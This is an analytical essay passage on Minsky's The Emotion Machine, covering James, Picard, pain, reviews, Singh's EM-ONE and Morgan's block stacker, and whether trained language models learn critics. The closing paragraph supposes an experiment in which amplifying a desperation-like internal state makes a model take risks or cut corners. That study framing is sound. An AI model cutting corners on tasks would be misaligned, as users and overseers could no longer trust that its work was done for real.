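Damasio's markers descend from an older theory. William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, argued in the nineteenth century that an emotion is the feeling of a bodily reaction. When a rival insults you, he thought, your body reacts as soon as you perceive the insult, and your feeling of that reaction is the anger. The usual assumption is that you get angry first and then clench your fist. James asked his readers to imagine rage and then take away the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the impulse to act. He thought only a cold judgment would be left.

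Minsky replied that the process must begin in the brain. People have to interpret a remark before it can insult them, so memories have to come between hearing the words and clenching the fist. He then gave two reasons why the body should react at all. The first is that a furious face can frighten off an opponent and, more generally, visible signs of a mental state make people's behaviour easier for others to predict. He suggested that the most common emotion words refer to states with such signs. The second is that the body can act as a simple memory. A mental state might fade within moments, but a tense body keeps sending signals back to the brain, which helps the state last. Minsky conceded that James might be right to this extent, since without the feedback a "cold and neutral" state might not persist long enough to become a cascade.

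This deals with the order of events better than it deals with James's thought experiment. James could agree that the brain has to interpret the insult and still hold that anger is the feeling of what the body does next. Minsky also named Stephen Hawking and Christopher Reeve, both paralysed, to show that the brain is in charge. They are good evidence that a person can think without moving, but a paralysed person may still have bodily signals such as a racing heart and a dry mouth. The memory idea is more promising because researchers could test it. If the body helps to maintain anger, then people who relax their faces and slow their breathing should stay angry for less time.

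In *Affective Computing* (1997), Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab, argued that computers would work better with people if they could recognise emotions from signs such as facial expression, tone of voice and skin conductance, and respond suitably. For example, a tutoring program that notices a student's frustration could offer a hint before the student gives up. Drawing on Damasio's patients, she also argued that some computers might benefit from emotional mechanisms of their own. If people with too little emotion make poor decisions, a machine built to reason without any might have similar trouble.

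Picard and Minsky agreed that emotion can serve intelligence, but they started from different problems. Much of Picard's work concerns interaction between people and machines, so a computer can succeed by her standards if it reads frustration correctly, even if it has no emotions. Minsky was concerned with how a mind manages itself, and his theory would apply to a machine that never met a person. He regarded both emotion and reasoning as selections of resources, so he did not think of emotion as something a designer adds to reasoning. The dispute over the gambling task leaves open whether the patients' lack of emotion caused their bad decisions. This weakens Picard's argument for giving machines emotions, but not her argument for machines that recognise emotions in people.

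### Pain, suffering and what emotions feel like

Neither a racing heart nor a change of resources seems to explain why anger or grief feels like anything. Minsky addressed this objection mostly by discussing pain, in the draft of the third chapter. He divided what follows an injury into pain, the sensation itself; hurting, its early effects; and suffering, which happens if those effects grow into a large cascade.

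In Minsky's example, Joan trips on a step and wakes the next day with a terrible pain in her knee. She tries to work on her report but drops her pen. She tries to fetch a pill, but the pain makes her sit down again. The goal of ending the pain takes over one mental resource after another, until she can hardly think of anything else. The disruption is useful if it makes her protect the knee. If nothing relieves the pain, it continues with no benefit to her. Minsky compared chronic suffering to a programming bug. The reaction to pain evolved before people could make long-term plans, so at first it had little to disrupt.

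When a fictional neurologist in the book asked for evidence, Minsky admitted that such cascades would be hard to demonstrate until brain scanners improved. In the meantime he pointed to the complaints of people in pain, such as lost mobility, shame at burdening their friends, fear of failure and being unable to think. These complaints fit his theory, but they would also fit a theory in which suffering is a simple feeling that causes all the disruption. Pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows certain brain injuries, is better evidence. People with it still recognise pain but do not find it unpleasant, and may laugh at it. Recognising pain and minding it must therefore depend on at least partly different processes.

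Another invented critic asked why the machinery could not do its job without making people uncomfortable. Minsky answered that "feeling uncomfortable" largely refers to the disruption of a person's other thoughts, and that pain would not protect anyone who could carry on as usual. A philosopher complained that he had described mental conditions and machinery without hinting at why they should produce an experience. Minsky replied that words like "experience" hide how little people know about the processes involved. He proposed that feelings are attempts by parts of the mind to describe its overall condition. He argued, as he had about remembered feelings in 1986, that such descriptions lose most of the detail, so people resort to comparisons such as "a knife" or "a hand of ice".

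This explains a good deal, including why distraction can relieve pain and why feelings are so hard to put into words. But disruption alone is not enough for suffering. A computer that spends all its time on one urgent task has also lost its other activities, and few people would think that it suffers. Nor is disruption always necessary for pain to feel bad, since a stubbed toe hurts at once, before any large cascade has had time to develop. Minsky could reply that the computer, unlike Joan, does not describe its own condition to itself, but a philosopher could then ask why producing such a description should feel like anything. Minsky thought that this question would lose its force as people learned more about how the mind works. He may be right, but his account of pain does not show that he is. It offers a plausible theory of how suffering affects a mind but does not fully explain what suffering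 is like.

### Reviews of the book

Richard Restak, a neurologist who reviewed the book for *The Washington Post* in December 2006, admired the way Minsky broke complicated mental activities into simpler ones, but thought Minsky was less successful at relating emotions to what happens in the brain. In *Book Review* (2009), a blogger named Todd instead welcomed the lack of brain science because he thought popular books on the subject relied too much on striking scans. He expected neuroscience to fill in the details of a framework much like Minsky's.

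The first comment under Todd's post is unsigned, but he thanked its writer as "professor", and other readers also took it to be Minsky's. The writer called Restak's criticism an "almost-paranoid attack" and cited research against one of his corrections. Restak had said that the developing brain loses cells through disuse and does not actively delete them. He was wrong on this point, because many young neurons die through an active process that their own genes control.

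Restak's general complaint is harder to dismiss, because Minsky did not tie his resources to places in the brain, which makes his theory difficult to test with evidence from brain damage. An injury like Elliot's can count against a theory only if the theory specifies what the injured part does. The draft also relies only on *Descartes' Error* for Elliot's case and doesn't mention the gambling task, although the Iowa group had published its best-known results eight years earlier.

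The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung was much more favourable. In a recommendation that Shortform reproduces, he called the book a summation of Minsky's lifetime of thinking about the brain and praised Minsky as a brilliant thinker and writer. He also remarked that Minsky had started out in neuroscience and given it up. He did not discuss in the recommendation whether critics and selectors exist.

Michael Starks gave the harshest verdict, calling the book the "dullest book by a major scientist I have ever read". In *Review of The Emotion Machine by Marvin Minsky*, he complained that much of the discussion was about 20 years out of date and that bright high-school students could have come up with the basic ideas in a short semester. He also accused Minsky of ignoring evolutionary psychology and the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Searle. Most of these complaints are about what Starks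 would rather have read, and he did not examine the critic-selector model or the account of suffering. But he also asked what could show that a computer was thinking or feeling. Minsky's theory supplies no test for feeling, but it suggests a way to test for thinking, which is to build a program with critics and selectors and see whether it can solve problems that a program without them cannot.

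## Evidence from programs and current AI models

Two doctoral students at MIT wrote programs based on *The Emotion Machine*. Push Singh, whom Minsky supervised, finished his in 2005, a year before the book came out. Bo Morgan, who had helped build the simulated world for Singh's program, finished his own in 2013.

### Push Singh's EM-ONE

*EM-ONE* (Singh, 2005) describes a program that controls two simulated robots, Green and Pink, as they build simple furniture from sticks and boards in a world with realistic physics. Each robot has a wheeled base, one arm and a hand that works like a magnet.

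The program contains several kinds of critic. Reactive critics compare a robot's goals with what it can see and propose an action. Deliberative critics work out what that action would lead to. Reflective critics search a record of the program's own recent steps for the cause of a mistake. Singh added "metacritics", which decide which of the other critics should run, so they do much of the job Minsky gave to selectors.

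Singh designed six layers and built the lowest three. His six layers differ slightly from Minsky's six levels because Singh merged instinctive and learned reactions into one layer and added a top layer for personal ideals. His three working layers therefore reach Minsky's fourth level, reflective thinking.

Most of the program's knowledge about its world comes from very short stories. In one, Green wants a stick that Pink is holding and grasps it. Pink concludes that Green wants the stick and lets go. The program can draw several lessons from this, including that grasping an object is a way to get it and that others may work out what you want from what you grasp. Singh preferred stories to general rules because they are easier to write and include the circumstances in which a lesson applies. But a lesson from a single story may be wrong elsewhere.

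Singh wrote the stories by hand and called the collection small. He also listed 20 critics he had thought of but not yet built, including one that detects when an easier method had been available. He estimated that solving a wide range of problems, even in this simple world, would take at least many thousands of pieces of knowledge.

### Building a table

In one scenario that the thesis follows in detail, Green's goal is to have a table, and it can see a board with some legs already attached. No story describes how to get a table, so a metacritic restates the goal using a story in which a table is a board with four sticks attached. A reactive critic then proposes attaching another stick, and deliberative critics predict that this will work. One of them suggests that Pink might pull the stick off, but the program rejects this because Pink is too far away.

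Green tries to attach the stick and fails. A metacritic detects that the result differs from the prediction and starts the reflective layer. A reflective critic searches the record and finds that the program had ignored a relevant story, in which a robot could not attach a stick because there was no room for it under the board. The critic changes the program so that later predictions use this story. When the program considers the same action again, it rejects the action and has nothing else to propose.

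Another metacritic responds by looking for a method that involves both robots, and finds a story in which Pink lifts the board while Green attaches the stick. A deliberative critic detects that Pink does not know what Green wants, so the program adds a step to the plan and Green calls "Help!"

Pink turns round and sees Green holding a stick. Green might be building a table or taking one apart, and the program scores the two explanations equally. It happens to choose the wrong one, and Pink starts to remove a leg. Green says "No!" A reflective critic traces the misunderstanding to Pink not having seen Green's first attempt, so Green tries to attach the stick again while Pink watches. This time Pink's critics infer the right goal. Pink lifts the board, and Green attaches the leg.

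The scenario is a good demonstration of what critics can add to a program. After each failure, the program looks for a specific cause, such as a story it did not use or an event its partner did not see, and the cause determines what it does next. But Singh wrote the critics and stories for this scenario, so he knew in advance what would go wrong. He also ran it as ten separate scenes, supplying the starting facts for each by hand and passing the program's chosen actions to the simulator himself. Many of the critics worked in more than one scene, which is modest evidence that they are general, but the scenario does not show that they could deal with a mistake Singh had not expected.

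Critics were also not specific to Minsky's theory of emotion. Singh traced them to the General Problem Solver of 1960, which acted to reduce the difference between the present situation and a goal, and to a program Gerald Sussman wrote at MIT in 1973 to find and fix bugs in plans. Even if EM-ONE had worked on hundreds of problems, it would have supported Minsky's account of problem solving much more than his account of emotion.

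### What Singh left out

In *Computing commonsense*, Singh, Minsky and Eslick (2004) expected the simulated world to allow quantitative evaluation. Singh later left this to future work in his thesis, where he suggested three ways to do it. Researchers could replace one critic with another and compare the results on the same task, remove the upper layers and see how much worse the program did, or test it on a catalogue of everyday problems of increasing difficulty. In his easiest example, a person climbs a ladder to fetch a box. In a harder one, the person has to build the ladder from loose parts, and should then refuse to climb it because the rungs do not fit tightly.

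Removing layers would have been the most informative test. Singh expected a purely reactive version to do reasonably well, and deliberation and then reflection to each improve it. If the full program had finished 60 tables out of 100 and a version without reflection had finished 58, reflection would have added little, however impressive it looked in the single scenario. If the version without reflection had finished only 20, Singh would have had strong evidence that reflection was useful.

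EM-ONE also lacked a mechanism Singh had originally planned, which he called panalogy (short for "parallel analogy"). A mind that switches methods normally loses time while the new method gathers the information it needs. In the 2004 design, when one part of the program records new information, it also updates related parts, including inactive ones, so that another method is ready to take over. Singh and colleagues gave the example of a robot planning a route that passes close to another robot, Robbie. The route planner also sends its result to a part that handles social matters, which predicts a delay because Robbie is talkative.

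This would make switching easier, but a resource that receives updates and draws conclusions from them while it is supposedly off is still doing some work, so "off" is less absolute than Minsky's descriptions suggest. His argument for switching depends heavily on how much of this background work a mind can do before its resources start to interfere with each other, which a program with panalogy could have shown.

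### Bo Morgan's block stacker

Morgan (2013), in *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems*, built Minsky's four lowest levels, keeping instinctive and learned reactions separate. He added a fifth layer that plans for the reflective layer the way the reflective layer plans for the deliberative one. His program had no critics as specific as Singh's, and he listed them as a future improvement. But the program could learn from the results of its own actions, which Singh had left mostly to later versions.

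The program controls a gripper that moves cubes and pyramids on a table. Morgan gave it about 100 plans written in simple English. In his main example, the goal is to get one block on top of another. The program tries the plan it learned most recently, "stack a cube on a pyramid", and predicts that it will work, but the cube slides off and lands on the table.

From this, the program's deliberative layer learns that a block dropped over a pyramid ends up on the table. Its reflective layer learns that picking the most recent plan for this kind of goal can lead to a failure. When the program tries again, the reflective layer predicts the same failure and chooses a method that starts with the oldest plan instead. That plan, "stack a pyramid on a cube", works.

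So the program changes how it searches for a plan, as well as which plan it carries out. This is a simple case of what Minsky meant by switching to another way to think. But starting with the oldest plan works here only because the right plan happens to be the oldest. Morgan acknowledged that the deliberative layer would eventually have found this plan on its own by going through all its plans.

His evaluation measured how much computation the extra layers needed. Each planning layer has to track patterns in the layer below, such as "a cube is on a pyramid", and turn English plans into steps it can carry out.

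| Planning layer | Patterns from the layer below | Steps to interpret a sample plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 174 | 3,003 |
| Reflective | 122 | 170 |
| Super-reflective (the added fifth layer) | 103 | 152 |

The higher layers of Morgan's program, which deal with its own thinking, needed less computing than the lower ones. Their plans are simpler to interpret because they don't mention shapes, colours or positions. The main exceptions were sentences that referred down through several layers, such as one about a plan that failed to avoid a failure in another plan. Interpreting such sentences took 18 steps for a reference to one layer, 92 for two and 125 for three, so Morgan kept them out of the plans that ran the upper layers. He also warned that the number of patterns might grow too large as the program gained experience.

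These results suggest that a machine can reflect without using too much computation, at least in a small world. They do not show how much reflection helps, because Morgan measured the amount of computation and not how often the program succeeded with and without its reflective layer.

### Emotion in the two programs

Neither program tested anything about emotion. Singh was mainly interested in common sense and hoped that his approach would eventually help to explain love, confusion, anger and hope. Morgan assigned knowledge about people's emotional states to the self-reflective level, which he had not built. In his English account of the block stacker, the program thinks "Oh no!" when the cube falls and "Yay!" when a plan works, but these words only mark a failure or a success.

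Both students described mechanisms that could have supported an experiment. Singh pointed out that a different set of metacritics could turn off all the upper layers and leave a robot purely reactive, which is close to Minsky's description of anger. A researcher could have triggered this state whenever Green failed several times in a row, then compared Green with a robot that stayed calm, both in emergencies and in careful work. Better performance in emergencies would have been some evidence that an anger-like state is useful. Morgan described a similar mechanism for hunger, in which a process checks at intervals for a bad physical state and suppresses deliberation when it finds one, but none of his measurements concerned this mechanism.

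Singh also speculated that a large system might become manic if too many critics were active and depressed if too few were. In a footnote to the same passage, he proposed instead that critics take control in depression, which agrees with Minsky's view. He may have had different kinds of critic in mind, since many of his also propose solutions. A program that simulated moods would have been valuable because it would have forced him to decide between the two accounts.

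### Minsky's forecast

In the talk published in 2008, Minsky described Singh's program as a small prototype with the first three levels. Singh had died in 2006, and Minsky said that nobody with the same abilities had appeared since. He wanted to assemble a group of researchers to develop the architecture, and hoped that in five or six years they would have a prototype that could do some of what a four-year-old does. He had been unable to get funding, and said he might threaten to write the program himself.

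Minsky also feared that AI would not "catch fire" until something like his architecture was working. He thought progress had been slow because nobody could combine two AI systems or easily add to someone else's. With his architecture in place, other people could contribute by adding the right critics and selectors.

The forecast of five or six years from 2008 meant 2013 or 2014. Morgan finished his block stacker in 2013, and it was far from matching a four-year-old. The missed forecast is weak evidence about whether the design could have worked, because Minsky never got the team or the money he had assumed.

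Minsky's fear about AI as a whole was wrong. By late 2026, neural networks had proved major theorems that had been open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their developers trained large networks on huge amounts of text and then rewarded them for good answers. AI was able to advance quickly without Minsky's design, an architecture with places for hand-written critics.

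This is also strong evidence against Minsky's advice to stop looking for simple principles. A fairly uniform network with a simple training rule has achieved much more than any program that researchers assembled from dissimilar parts. It is weaker evidence against his picture of a finished mind as a collection of many specialised parts, because training, like natural selection, may be a simple process that produces such parts.

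### Whether trained models learn to switch

A defender of Minsky could therefore reply that these models have learned critics and selectors for themselves. This is plausible, because people often write about noticing a mistake and changing their approach, and a model that learns from their writing could learn to do the same. Singh suggested in 2005 that programs might learn ways to think from stories about what characters are thinking, and from texts in which authors develop and reject arguments. Rewarding a model for correct answers should then strengthen any habit that gets it unstuck. Models that write out their reasoning do often try one method, write that it isn't working, and try another.

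However, the remark alone is weak evidence. In EM-ONE, a separate part of the program detects the failure and activates something else. A language model might write "let me try another way" because those words often follow a failed attempt, even though its internal processes stay much the same. Also, if the reply counts every capable AI as having learned critics, no AI could be evidence against the theory.

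Some large models are designed to switch parts of themselves on and off. In a "mixture of experts", a small component called a router selects a few groups of parameters for each word or part of a word, and the other groups stay unused. This saves computing and resembles Minsky's idea that only some resources should be active at once. But the router makes a new selection each time, whereas Minsky's ways to think have to persist. The router also need not detect that a method has failed.

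EM-ONE suggests a better test for a critic. Removing a critic should stop the program from switching methods but leave the individual methods intact. For example, if someone deleted the metacritic that compares predictions with results, Green could still grasp sticks and attach them when there was room, but it would never ask for help after its first failure.

To look for something similar in a neural network, researchers can find a pattern of internal activity that appears when an approach is failing, in both mathematics and programming, and then suppress it. If the model then keeps repeating the failed approach, but still uses another method well when told to switch, the pattern would be working as a critic. If suppressing it made the model worse at everything, there would be no reason to call the pattern a critic. If it is a critic, strengthening it when nothing is wrong should also make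 the model abandon a good approach. To find a selector as well, researchers would have to show that the pattern turns other processes on and off, and that the change lasts.

Researchers can apply the same method to emotion. They can find the model activity that accompanies desperation in stories, strengthen it while the model works on an unrelated task, and see whether the model takes more risks or cuts corners. If it does, that would show that a state related to an emotion affects the model's choices, as Minsky's theory would suggest. But a model needs some representation of desperation just to predict what desperate people write, and this representation could influence its choices without switching off any other resources. The experiment also wouldn't show whether the model feels anything.
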